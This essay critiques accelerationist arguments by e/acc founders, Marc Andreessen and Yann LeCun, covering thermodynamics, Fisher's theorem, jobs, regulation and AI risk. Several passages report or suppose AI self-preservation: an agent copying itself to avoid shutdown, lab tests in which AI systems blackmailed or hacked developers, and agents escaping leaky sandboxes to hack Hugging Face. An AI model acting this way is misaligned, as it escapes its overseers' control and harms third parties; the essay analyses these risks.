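### What Crooks's relation compares

The first premise borrows from real physics but names the wrong theorem. Jezos and bayeslord derive it from a "fluctuation dissipation theorem", which is an approximation for small disturbances, whereas the results of Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks are exact, as *Colloquium. Quantum Fluctuation Relations* (2010) points out. Jezos and bayeslord need the result Crooks published in 1999 in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*.

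Imagine pushing a small system from one condition to another many times and measuring how much entropy, ω, each run produces. Then apply the same push backwards and count how often the system gives back exactly that much. Crooks found that

P(forward run produces ω) ÷ P(reverse run produces −ω) = e^ω

where e is about 2.718 and ω is a pure number (physicists get it by dividing the entropy by Boltzmann's constant). If ω is 1, the forward run is about 2.7 times as likely as its rewind. If ω is 10, it is about 22,000 times as likely. A billiard ball rolling at two metres a second carries about a third of a joule, and when friction has turned that into heat, ω is about 8 × 10¹⁹. Nobody will ever see the cloth hand its heat back and set the ball rolling.

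This is presumably where the word "exponentially" in the *Notes* comes from. But Crooks's relation compares a process with its reversal, not one future with another. Burning petrol in air produces a lot of entropy, and the burned mixture will not turn back into petrol, yet a can of petrol can sit in a garage for years because nothing has lit it.

Jeremy England, the physicist whose work Jezos and bayeslord cite, did try to compare futures. His equation applies to a system that sits in surroundings at a steady temperature while some outside force does work on it, as sunlight does on a pond. It gives the relative odds that the system ends up in state B instead of state C. A LessWrong post, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, goes through the equation term by term. Four things raise the odds of B:

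- B is closer to thermal equilibrium, the state in which nothing more happens.
- The way back from B is easier, which usually means the way there is easier too.
- The routes to B dissipate more work on average.
- The amount they dissipate varies less from one route to another.

Only the third matches the e/acc premise, and the other three can outweigh it. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), which England co-wrote, concludes from simple examples that dissipation is "sometimes, but not always" linked to irreversible change. It suggests that adaptation can be expected in systems with many moving parts that are driven hard enough.

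The idea has some support. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) cites simulations in which driven systems organised themselves into states that depended on how they had previously dissipated energy. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review, goes further and treats paths with higher dissipation as generally more likely. But physicists have not settled how widely the idea applies. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) still calls it a hypothesis, in which the dissipation term "can" dominate. *Entropy and Frenesy* (2026) argues that a "frenetic" component selects the structure, which concerns how readily a system moves around rather than how much entropy it produces. In its example of a flute, energy from the player's breath is necessary but does not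 by itself determine the note.

### England's limit on self-replication

England's other famous result concerns things that copy themselves. As Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, writes it, the entropy Δs produced in making one copy must satisfy

Δs ≥ ln(g ÷ δ)

where g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself and δ is the rate at which it falls back into the exact ingredients it came from. Something that copies itself every hour and would fall apart in about four years has a ratio of about 35,000, so each copy must produce at least 10.5 units of entropy.

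This sets a maximum growth rate. A replicator that dissipates more heat can grow faster, but the limit doesn't cause it to do so. The maximum is also lower for more durable replicators. *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) considers a molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, that doubles every hour. The molecule must release at least about 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts so much longer that its minimum would be 16, so it could not copy itself through the same reaction at that speed.

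England also estimated the minimum heat that the bacterium *E. coli* must give off to reproduce, assuming that it divides every 20 minutes and that the bonds in its proteins last about 600 years. By his estimate, the bacterium gives off less than three times that minimum. He admired this efficiency and suggested that a better estimate might show the cell to be even closer to the limit, and so even better adapted. Jezos and bayeslord draw nearly the opposite lesson from his work, that life that turns free energy into entropy faster is "more optimal".

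Kolchinsky doubts that there is any such limit on growth and decay rates. He extended the formula to a population of n replicators and found that the required entropy per copy becomes ln(g ÷ δ) + ln n, which grows without end as the population grows. That is impossible for a real replicator. The problem is the assumption that each replicator turns back into its ingredients at a fixed rate. Bacteria instead die and leave waste, which is a separate process, and no universal law connects its speed to the entropy produced in copying. Kolchinsky uses the same general theory as England, so he objects to this application of it, not to the underlying physics.

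### Trees, planets and black holes

The LessWrong post uses a thought experiment to test whether England's equation might still be a useful guide to which worlds fill up with life. A tree and its soil are sealed behind a wall that lets through only light and heat. The leaves turn sunlight into sugar and eventually into waste heat. Bare soil turns the same sunlight into heat directly, so removing the tree makes little difference to the total heat produced. In time, the sealed tree dies and rots.

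Planets give a similar result. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total, yet it is lifeless. Someone predicting which planet had life would need to know about water, temperature and chemistry, which they would have studied anyway.

The equation does not apply to the universe as a whole, because nothing outside the universe is known to drive it. If the universe did tend towards whatever produces the most entropy, it would tend towards black holes. By England's figures, growing a kilogram of bacteria (dry weight) produces roughly 10²⁷ units of entropy. Dropping a kilogram of anything into a black hole as heavy as the Sun produces about 10⁴⁷. The post concludes that no amount of breeding could produce as much entropy as black holes do.

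Defenders of e/acc could answer that they want energy put to good use, not wasted. Jezos and bayeslord do sometimes write that civilisation should turn free energy into "utility" and not into entropy. But utility does not appear in Crooks's relation or in England's equation, so the physics does not support making it the goal, and defenders would have to argue for it on other grounds.

### Markets, variety and Fisher's theorem

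The second premise, about life and intelligence, mostly restates natural selection, which can be explained without thermodynamics. Intelligence clearly can help organisms survive and reproduce, though bacteria have done well for billions of years without it.

Calling capitalism an intelligence is a reasonable metaphor, since prices and profits move resources in response to information that no single person has. But if Yudkowsky's 2002 conclusion about intelligence and goals is right, the metaphor offers no reassurance about what the market is optimizing for or whether people could survive the result.

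For the value of variety, Jezos and bayeslord cite a theorem that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In its simplest form, where fitness means number of offspring and offspring inherit it exactly,

rise in average fitness per generation = variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

| Offspring per individual | Average now | Variance | Average in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
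| Everyone has 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Half have 1, half have 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Half have 0, half have 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

In Fisher's theorem, more variety means faster improvement. But Fisher's own version covers only the effect of natural selection on inherited differences, so a worsening environment can cancel the gain. "Fitness" in the theorem means success at leaving descendants, so a microbe that causes disease can have high fitness.

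The bottom row improves fastest because half of its members leave no descendants. A population can survive such losses, as can a venture capitalist who backs a hundred startups and expects most to fail. Humanity has only one planet and no other civilisations whose failures it can learn from. If one company's AI escapes everyone's control, the harm extends beyond that company. Verdon recognises the problem on a smaller scale. He told Manifold that governments do not face the competition that weeds out bad companies, and that applying it to whole countries would be devastating for their people.

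In the same conversation, Hsu put the partial accelerationist's position to Verdon, which is to keep as much variety as possible but reduce the chance of outcomes that go very badly for humans. Verdon answered that nobody can do this, because the rare good surprises and the rare disasters come together, and a society that suppresses one loses the other. He compared it to the stock market, where people who take calculated risks grow rich, unlike those who stay out.

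The comparison with investing better supports the other side. Sensible investors do make that trade by never staking everything on one bet, which lets them stay in the market long enough to gain. A society could likewise allow thousands of risky experiments in medicine or energy, where failure is recoverable, and refuse the few that could make further experiments impossible. Verdon's argument does apply if nobody can identify those few in advance, or if the power needed to stop them would stifle everything else. Those are serious objections, but neither Fisher's theorem nor the physics supports them.

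### From "the universe favours this" to "we should do this"

Even if the physics were right and the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, it would not follow that anyone should help. The LessWrong post points out that nature also had a strong tendency towards infant death, and people fought it. One reader, commenting under the *Notes*, imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. People cannot infer what ought to happen from facts about what happens without some judgement about what is good, a point that goes back to the philosopher David Hume.

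E/acc therefore needs a judgement about what is good. Its followers might hold that more intelligence is good in itself. Many people could at least consider that moral view, but it would be just as plausible without Jeremy England's papers. Or they might hold that whatever wins is good, in which case they would have to call a pandemic good if it won.

A common reply is that arguing over values is pointless because nobody can stop the process. Verdon told Hsu that progress is inevitable and that people have no power to stop it. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) objects to this "technological imperative", which its promoters frame as inevitable. The LessWrong post gives the example of a person thrown from an aeroplane, who does not get to choose whether to obey gravity. If acceleration were a law like that, it would need no movement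 to promote it. Elsewhere in the interview, Verdon says that the world is much more steerable than people think, and that AI policy would have turned out badly if nobody had campaigned as he did. If so, other people can steer it too, including towards a slower pace.

A more consistent version of the argument is that the direction of change is fixed, but who takes part in it is still undecided. Verdon's slogan is "accelerate or die". Hsu imagines a world divided into one region that slows AI down and another that develops it without restraint, and both men expect the second to dominate. This gives people a reason to act, though the reason is self-interest and not the will of the universe. Like Shane Legg's point about careful AI developers, it is a stronger argument against slowing down alone than against an agreement among all the leading countries. Verdon dismisses such an agreement because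 he thinks China and the United States would both cheat.

Even if superintelligence is inevitable, thermodynamics doesn't determine whether it arrives in 2028 or 2040. People could still have good reason to slow its development to make its arrival safer.

### Would humans survive?

The argument explains humanity's rise by claiming that whatever captures energy best tends to win. The same claim implies that machines would tend to replace people if they became better at capturing energy. Jezos and bayeslord more or less accept this. They write that intelligence will have to move to non-biological forms to reach the stars, and that people will one day see attachment to the human form as they now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

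They offer two consolations. One is that if every species in humanity's ancestry had feared evolutionary forks, humans would never have appeared. That is true, but those species are gone, and humans are now in their position. The other is meant for readers who would accept machine successors as long as the machines were conscious. "Zombie" intelligences, which think but feel nothing, would supposedly lose out to conscious ones. This assumes that consciousness is a competitive advantage, but they give no evidence for it, and the winner might be a very capable machine with no experiences.

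Hsu asked Verdon what he would tell someone attached to "this ape body", for whom nothing could make up for the loss of humanity. Verdon said he understood the feeling, since evolution selects for creatures that want their genes to last, but he thought people should step back from it. He expects some people to stay exactly as they are and gradually lose out, others to redesign their genes with help from AI or merge with machines through implants, and some minds to be purely synthetic. He says he is at peace with this. He would like a partnership in which machines serve human interests and people learn to care whether machines persist.

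He thinks people who expect conflict are projecting human greed onto software. He says present-day AIs have "little to no interest" in preserving themselves because they start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down, like the man without a memory in the film *Memento*. The tests in which AI systems blackmailed or hacked their developers are evidence against this, and so is his own theory that whatever lasts is whatever works to keep itself going. If the theory is right, AIs that try to survive should become more common among many competing AIs, and the free market he recommends would help to select them.

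### Verdon's case in 2026

Verdon still wants to ground morality in physics, but in the Manifold interview he relies less on entropy. He now says that the good is persistence. He argues that systems that last must capture free energy, and that to keep capturing it in a changing world they must become smarter. He measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. Pleasure and pain matter to him only as rough signals of whether a creature is likely to survive, and he thinks a morality based on them leads to slot machines and drugs. He says he is working with researchers from the school of the neuroscientist Karl Friston to turn these ideas into peer-reviewed papers.

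This version avoids the black-hole objection because Verdon no longer wants entropy for its own sake. But persistence, energy use and intelligence don't always increase together. Extropic aims to get far more intelligence from each watt, which would be pointless if energy use were the goal. Verdon says the ultimate good is total intelligence, which is energy use multiplied by intelligence per watt.

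Persistence is also an odd basis for full acceleration. Somebody who wants civilisation to last as long as possible should worry most about whatever might end it, and should accept some delay to reduce that risk, much as Bostrom argued in 2003. Verdon answers that delay is dangerous too, because a stagnant world might have no defence against an asteroid. But on Ord's figures, natural disasters are so rare that any believable estimate of the danger from AI is far greater than the risk from ten more years of exposure to them. Verdon can avoid this conclusion if he thinks the danger from AI is practically zero, or if a civilisation of machines would count as a continuation of ours.

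His most distinctive claim is that predictions of doom help bring it about. He calls this "hyperstition", a word from Land's circle for a fiction that makes itself real. He says that brains steer the world towards whatever they expect, as a car goes where the driver is looking, and that AI doom would become much less likely if people stopped thinking about it.

He gives some more concrete mechanisms. Researchers who study dangerous viruses to guard against them may create one and let it escape. People who threaten to bomb data centres could provoke a future AI that did want to survive. And by describing superintelligence so vividly, he argues, Yudkowsky and his allies convinced the heads of AI companies that it would be immensely valuable and supplied them with talented recruits who took the idea seriously. This last point has some merit. One of the documentary makers remarked that Sam Altman,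 the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with some influence, and that people in Berkeley's safety community now regret helping to speed things up.

But these examples show that particular actions taken in response to a fear can backfire, not that the fear itself causes the disaster. Warnings often help prevent harm. Chemists predicted in the 1970s that certain gases would destroy the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out, and the layer began to recover. Harm can also occur without fear, as when viruses spread among people who have never thought about them. If misaligned AI is dangerous for technical reasons, ignoring it will not help. To show that it isn't, Verdon needs to argue about the technology.

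He told Manifold that he used to want government completely decentralised but now thinks some balance is necessary. He reasons that little information reaches the top of a society, so the top should impose only a few simple controls, as when a central bank sets one interest rate and leaves other decisions to everyone else. He could imagine some AI regulation of that kind, but he does not think any current proposal has the right scope, and he prefers no regulation until people understand how the technology works.

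## 2023: the market case for full acceleration

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May, many of the field's best-known scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

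Marc Andreessen published his answer, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), a week later. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). The essay does not use e/acc's thermodynamic arguments. Andreessen starts from the observation that smarter people do better at almost everything, from staying healthy to settling conflicts. He argues that AI would add to everyone's intelligence by giving each child a tutor and each scientist a collaborator, so he considers building it a moral obligation. He then goes through five risks that people attribute to AI and dismisses four of them.

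### Can a machine have aims?

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will kill everyone a "category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. It "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", he writes, because it is not alive, and it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a fellow venture capitalist joked that this sentence could win a prize for squeezing in so many questionable assumptions.

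The main assumption is that only living things can pursue goals. But a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without wanting anything, and chess and Go programs pursue a much harder goal. Yann LeCun, who rejects existential risk as firmly as Andreessen does, explains how in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). One part of the program proposes promising moves, another rates the positions they lead to, and the program keeps the best. When a game ends, the training procedure works backwards from the result and corrects the ratings of earlier moves. The program will capture an undefended queen even though it feels nothing about winning.

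People who worry about extinction say a system has a goal if it chooses actions according to where they lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if its operators can switch it off, and a 99% chance if it first copies itself to another computer. If it rates plans only by their chance of success, it will copy itself, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money, passwords and computing power. None of this requires malice. Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that when indifferent AIs take the world's resources, "we tend to die as a side effect".

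This reasoning refutes the claim that extinction by AI is a category error, but it does not show that extinction is likely. Developers might succeed in rating plans so that those in which the agent copies itself score very low, and a model that has mostly learned to imitate human writing may have little reason to plan for power at all. That last objection is much stronger than the toaster comparison, but it has weakened since 2023 because developers now also train models to complete long tasks. The laboratory tests in which AI systems blackmailed or hacked their developers suggest that some already treat being switched off as an obstacle.

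Andreessen also asks what would falsify the fear of AI and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. This was a fair challenge in 2023, when few people had a precise answer. Researchers cannot test extinction in advance, but they have since begun to test for steps towards it, such as a model deceiving its overseers or resisting shutdown. Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals implies that these tests should find no such behaviour.

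The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that its description of AI keeps changing. Andreessen calls the AI tutor "infinitely compassionate" and says it offers a machine version of infinite love, but a few pages later, when he discusses danger, he describes AI as only code. He could reply that he means the tutor will behave compassionately, whatever it feels, but then a machine could also behave ruthlessly without feeling anything.

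### Speech, jobs and inequality

The second risk is that AI will damage society by producing hateful or false material. Andreessen accepts that every country bans some speech. But he sits on the board of Meta, which owns Facebook, and he concluded from the fights over social media that restrictions always spread. Once a company can remove the worst material, governments and activists press it to remove more. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so a small group that decided what it may produce would have great power over everyone else.

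Many people who want AI regulated share that concern, but restrictions do not always spread. Meta, for example, dropped its American fact-checking programme in January 2025. Andreessen also calls this kind of speech control "AI alignment", which confuses two problems. People with different politics will disagree about which opinions a chatbot should express, but they would all want an agent that does what they asked and leaves other people's computers alone. This matters even more if AI really is going to control everything.

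On jobs, Andreessen gives the standard economic argument. People who expect machines to cause permanent unemployment assume that there is a fixed amount of work to do, an error economists call the lump of labour fallacy. When a machine makes a product cheaper, customers spend what they save on other things that somebody has to make. Workers who use the machine produce more per hour, so employers can pay them more. Andreessen points out that after two decades of alarm about outsourcing and automation, the world in 2019 had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

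That is a good account of what happened when machines took over some tasks and left the rest to people. Andreessen thinks it would hold even if AI replaced all existing labour, because human wants are endless. But new wants create jobs for people only where people are the cheapest way to satisfy them. In a second essay that year, he relies on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, because their time is limited. He says this principle guarantees high employment at any level of technology.

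Suppose an AI does in one hour what takes a person five, and costs $1 an hour to run. No employer will pay a person more than 20 cents an hour for that work. While AI is scarce, its price stays high and people can earn a good living doing the work it isn't available for. If companies can keep adding copies at $1 an hour, Ricardo's principle still implies that people will have something to sell, but not that they will earn enough to live on. Machine-made goods would also become cheaper, which would help, but the price of land and energy might not fall.

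Much of the disagreement about jobs comes from disagreement about how capable AI will become. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* argues that low and high forecasts of AI's economic effects differ largely because AI researchers expect AGI while most economists do not, and because the low forecasts cover only models like those of recent years. LeCun sides with the economists. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls the idea that AI will erase 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid", partly because new technologies have historically taken about 15 years to deliver their productivity gains.

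On inequality, Andreessen argues that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everybody. His example is Tesla, which started with an expensive sports car, used the profits to develop cheaper models, and made Elon Musk the richest man in the world. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2% of the value their technology creates, while the rest goes to society.

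He is probably right that most people will be able to use AI, and companies were already giving it away in 2023. But as the Tesla example also shows, a company can sell to millions of people and still make its owner extraordinarily rich, so wealth inequality can grow even as access becomes more equal. Two per cent of an enormous sum still gives a handful of companies a great deal of money and political influence. People who lost their wages to AI would also need another source of income before they could buy much.

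Unemployment and inequality on this scale would do great damage, but voters could respond with taxes, benefits or new rules. A partial accelerationist could therefore think Andreessen is wrong about both and still want most AI to advance quickly.

### Criminals, terrorists and the limits of existing law

Andreessen accepts the fifth risk, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He thinks a ban would be hopeless, because AI is mathematics and code that anybody can learn from free courses, and stopping it would take a world government that monitored every computer. Hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, so he proposes relying on existing laws and banning new harmful uses as people identify them. He would also use AI for defence, for example by using cryptographic signatures to prove that a video is real, or by helping the people who protect networks and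 watch for disease.

This is sensible for most crime. When criminals invent a new fraud, the first victims suffer, the police and banks learn how it works, and legislators fill any gap. But this approach requires society to survive the first cases. A law against bioweapons does little good after an engineered disease has spread round the world, and the threat of prison does not deter someone who expects to die in the attack. Andreessen adds defence because he sees that punishment is not enough, but he gives no reason to think that defence will succeed in cases where society could not recover from a single failure.

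His description of AI as "like air" does not fit the most advanced systems. Anyone can copy a model once its maker has published it, but training a leading one takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that are hard to hide. A government could monitor the chips and data centres without monitoring every laptop.

Jacobs asks who would build the defences if government is supposed to keep out of the way. Andreessen addresses this in his closing plan, where he asks governments to work with companies on each area of risk, as well as on disease and climate. He objects to rules for developers but not to public spending on protection. He thinks big companies, startups and people who publish their models freely should all be able to build as fast as they can, partly so that the United States stays ahead of China.

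### Do safety rules protect the big companies?

Andreessen compares the campaign for AI rules to the campaign for alcohol prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was ruining society, while bootleggers supported it because they made fortunes selling illegal alcohol. In AI, he sees the Baptists as people who sincerely fear a catastrophe and the bootleggers as chief executives who want rules that would keep out new competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and his example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the same banks are now much larger.

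A plausible mechanism is that fixed regulatory costs weigh more heavily on smaller projects. A $1 million safety review would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million model and 10% to the cost of a $10 million one. Andreessen may also have had a recent example in mind. Three weeks before he published, Sam Altman had told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems, although Altman added that the rules should spare smaller companies.

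The best early test of Andreessen's theory was California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or comparable damage. If the theory were right, the leading companies should have supported the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Andreessen's own firm. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed it, according to Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun*. Anthropic said after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and Musk, who owned a competing AI company, backed the bill. The governor vetoed it, objecting in part that it applied only to the largest models.

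So most of the supposed bootleggers fought the rule. Andreessen's defenders can reply that companies may like regulation in general, or regulation they help to write, and still dislike a particular bill that exposes them to lawsuits. But this makes the theory very hard to test, since it would explain both support and opposition. Their second reply is a serious argument about how to write the law. Small companies can suffer from a rule that exempts them, because many startups build on models that Meta and others publish for free, and a publisher worried about liability might stop.

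A year later Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, opposed by industry groups, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. The law's heaviest duties fell on companies of Anthropic's size, which counts against the cynical view that Anthropic was a bootlegger, supporting regulation for its own gain.

People's motives do not settle whether the danger is real, and Andreessen concedes that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. He then spends several paragraphs comparing people who worry about AI to an apocalypse cult and describing safety researchers as "paid to be doomers". Jacobs follows one of the links Andreessen gives for such paid attacks and finds Stanford researchers who reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns. Jacobs adds that Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, gets richer if AI succeeds. If being paid discredits the researchers,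 Andreessen's investments discredit him too, so it is better to disregard both and look at the reasons each side gives.

### What the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" adds

In October 2023 Andreessen turned his defence of AI into a general philosophy in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). Its list of "patron saints" begins with Beff Jezos and bayeslord and includes Nick Land. Andreessen shares their admiration for markets as a form of intelligence and their taste for variety and risk, but he wants machines to serve people. He writes that humans will always be the masters of technology and hopes for a population of 50 billion or more, whereas Guillaume Verdon accepts machine successors.

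Andreessen's central argument is that everything good depends on growth, because a society that stops growing starts fighting over what it has. Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, so he concludes that technology, directed by free markets, is the only lasting source.

Intelligence and energy are the two inputs he cares about most. Smarter machines would find better ways to produce energy, and cheap energy would run more machines, so he wants to put them in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He proposes to raise everybody to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand, which would already run into physical limits on Earth. If eight billion people each used a thousand times as much energy as an American does today, their total power use would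 equal more than two-fifths of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nuclear reactors could supply it without the carbon emissions, but the waste heat would still warm the planet by more than 30°C. Most of this growth would therefore have to happen in space. His argument about poverty and cheap energy is strong for much smaller increases, which could still do enormous good.

In his best-known sentence about AI, Andreessen calls deaths that it could have prevented, had people not slowed it down, "a form of murder". Delay does kill people, as Yudkowsky said of drug approval, but haste might too. If AI could both cure diseases and cause a catastrophe, the size and probability of each effect both matter. Andreessen never makes this comparison because he puts the chance of catastrophe at zero. Without that premise, either side could accuse the other of murder.

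Other accelerationists do weigh the harm of an AI catastrophe against the benefits of AI. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* counts a catastrophe as the death of the eight billion people now alive, leaves out the vast number who might have lived later, and compares that loss with the billions of lives AI could save or improve. The answer then depends on estimates of the risk and the benefits, which people have since tried to make.

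Andreessen also tends to credit the most powerful AI with benefits that simpler systems can provide. Car crashes are among the causes of death he expects AI to fix. LeCun told Manyika, a senior executive at Google, that automatic emergency braking has cut frontal collisions by 40%. This braking relies on a kind of neural network that LeCun pioneered. He also said that the AI models that work well for proteins are specialised. If governments sped up the development of systems like these, in line with differential technological development, the only lives lost by delaying superintelligence would be those that the simpler systems could not save.

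Both essays appeal to history. People predicted disaster from electric light, cars and radio, but those technologies made life better. Andreessen cites the Pessimists Archive, a collection of such failed warnings, and blames the precautionary principle (roughly, the rule that a new technology should wait until someone shows it is safe) for stopping the spread of nuclear power. This history is good evidence against routine alarm. Jacobs asks about the warnings that came true, which the archive leaves out. In the 1920s, doctors warned that lead in petrol would poison the public, and drivers went on burning it for most of the century.

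The record of past technologies is even weaker evidence about extinction. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it, so historians will never find such a case, however dangerous the past was. Earlier technologies such as electric light also didn't make plans. They are a good guide to AI as long as it remains a tool that people direct, and the dispute is about whether it will.

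More recently Andreessen has emphasised how slowly the world changes. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argues that utopians and doomers both overestimate how fast change will come, because a world of eight billion people is messy. *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) discusses the barriers to change, many of which Andreessen blames on regulation and policy. Slow change is a more realistic reason for calm than his toaster comparison, but he wants to remove many of the barriers, and hospitals and schools that take years to adopt AI would do little to hold back an agent that had escaped onto the internet.

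### Why Yann LeCun is not worried

Andreessen thinks machines cannot have goals, but LeCun, who left Meta to start AMI Labs, is trying to build machines that have them. LeCun says there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, so his confidence about the outcome depends on how they get there and who will be in charge.

LeCun expects the route to be slow because he thinks large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are missing something essential. They learn to predict the next word in a text, which works because the number of words is limited and a model can give each one a probability. This approach fails for video, where nobody can predict every detail. A person who pushes a glass off a table cannot foresee where each splinter will land, but knows that the glass will fall and probably break. LeCun wants AI to learn "world models"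 that likewise ignore unpredictable details and predict the results of a given action. The AI could then search for actions that lead to a desired result, even in an unfamiliar situation. Some language models generate many answers and pick the best, which he regards as a primitive version of this search.

At a press conference in Seoul in October 2026, according to the Korean outlet iNews24, he said that AI taking over the world is science fiction and that today's systems are not clever enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software development, he said, they mostly reproduce what people already know. He said that AI improves gradually and separately in many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with superhuman powers.

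The exception he makes is large, because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software, and Amodei reports that AI is already speeding up the development of its successors. As recently as May, LeCun had told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning". He may still be right that they don't understand the physical world, but a system could do serious damage through computer networks without that understanding. And gradual progress helps only if people use the time to fix what goes wrong.

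He expects the machines that follow language models to be safe by design. According to dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he wants them to pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails. A guardrail would rule out certain plans during the search, even if they would serve the objective well. The same summary says he compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation have made very low. In Seoul he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

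This proposal is serious, and more promising than hoping that a trained model turns out well. But its designers would have to write guardrails against every harmful plan a very capable machine might find, and the machine's world model would have to identify harm in its predictions. Meeting both requirements would mean solving much of the alignment problem. Aviation became safe through strict regulation and decades of crashes that investigators could study, so LeCun's comparison is a poor argument for Andreessen's programme, which would leave developers free of such rules. The comparison also concerns machines that nobody has yet built, while companies are rapidly developing the kind LeCun considers a dead end.

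LeCun also does not think that smarter machines would take charge. He told Manyika that AI systems will be like a staff of research assistants who may be better at science than their supervisor, and that "we will still be their boss". He compares this to the relationship between a professor and a doctoral student, though he notes that the student is supposed to become independent eventually. People can manage cleverer subordinates because those subordinates share most of their managers' interests, cannot copy themselves, and answer to the law. LeCun assumes that machines will follow instructions, but his opponents doubt this.

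The events of 2026 have not changed Yann LeCun's mind. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing the attack. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun blames poor oversight. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside leaky, badly designed test environments ("sandboxes"), and that such incidents are totally preventable.

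LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented that attack. But if the agents were only trying to complete their task, the attack illustrates the argument he rejects, that an ordinary goal can lead a system to do harm nobody requested. He also says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The same laboratories would have to contain a much more capable system, so the fact that such attacks can be prevented is reassuring only if the laboratories learn how to prevent them in time.

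LeCun also objects to the effects of the warnings, and told Axios that a small proportion of high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. He said AI executives exaggerate because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". These are good reasons to speak carefully, but a claim can frighten people and still be true. LeCun has a commercial interest too, because AMI Labs is betting that its competitors' method will fail.

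Other senior researchers agree with him. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and thinks the young employees who fear it have little experience building real products (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared LeCun's Turing Award, are deeply concerned. Bengio told CBS News in November 2026 that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

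## 2023: why some critics accept ordinary harms but not existential risk

Some of Marc Andreessen's opponents on AI risk in 2023 agreed with him about nearly everything else. They thought regulation had made housing scarce, slowed medical progress and kept energy dirty, and they wanted most technology to move faster. So they had to explain why they took warnings about superintelligence seriously when they thought so many earlier warnings had done harm, and nuclear power was the hardest case for them to address.

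### The campaign against nuclear power

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, says in his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?* that he constantly thinks about the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s. He writes that they felt certain they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. In his account, they caused reactors to face so much bureaucracy that countries burned fossil fuels instead, which helped create today's climate crisis.

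The accident record supports him. The 1986 Chernobyl explosion, the worst accident in the history of nuclear power, killed about 30 people within months, and a UN-backed assessment estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from it. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills at least a million people every year by most estimates. His account of the cause is easier to dispute, because reactors were expensive to finance while coal and gas were cheap. The protesters probably deserve only part of the blame.

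Aaronson's main lesson is that clever, well-meaning people were certain about a frightening technology and got it badly wrong. He therefore declines to endorse any detailed forecast about AI, whether it ends in utopia or extinction. He also applies the lesson to his own example, noting that the activists will have saved civilisation after all if global warming turns out to be holding off an ice age.

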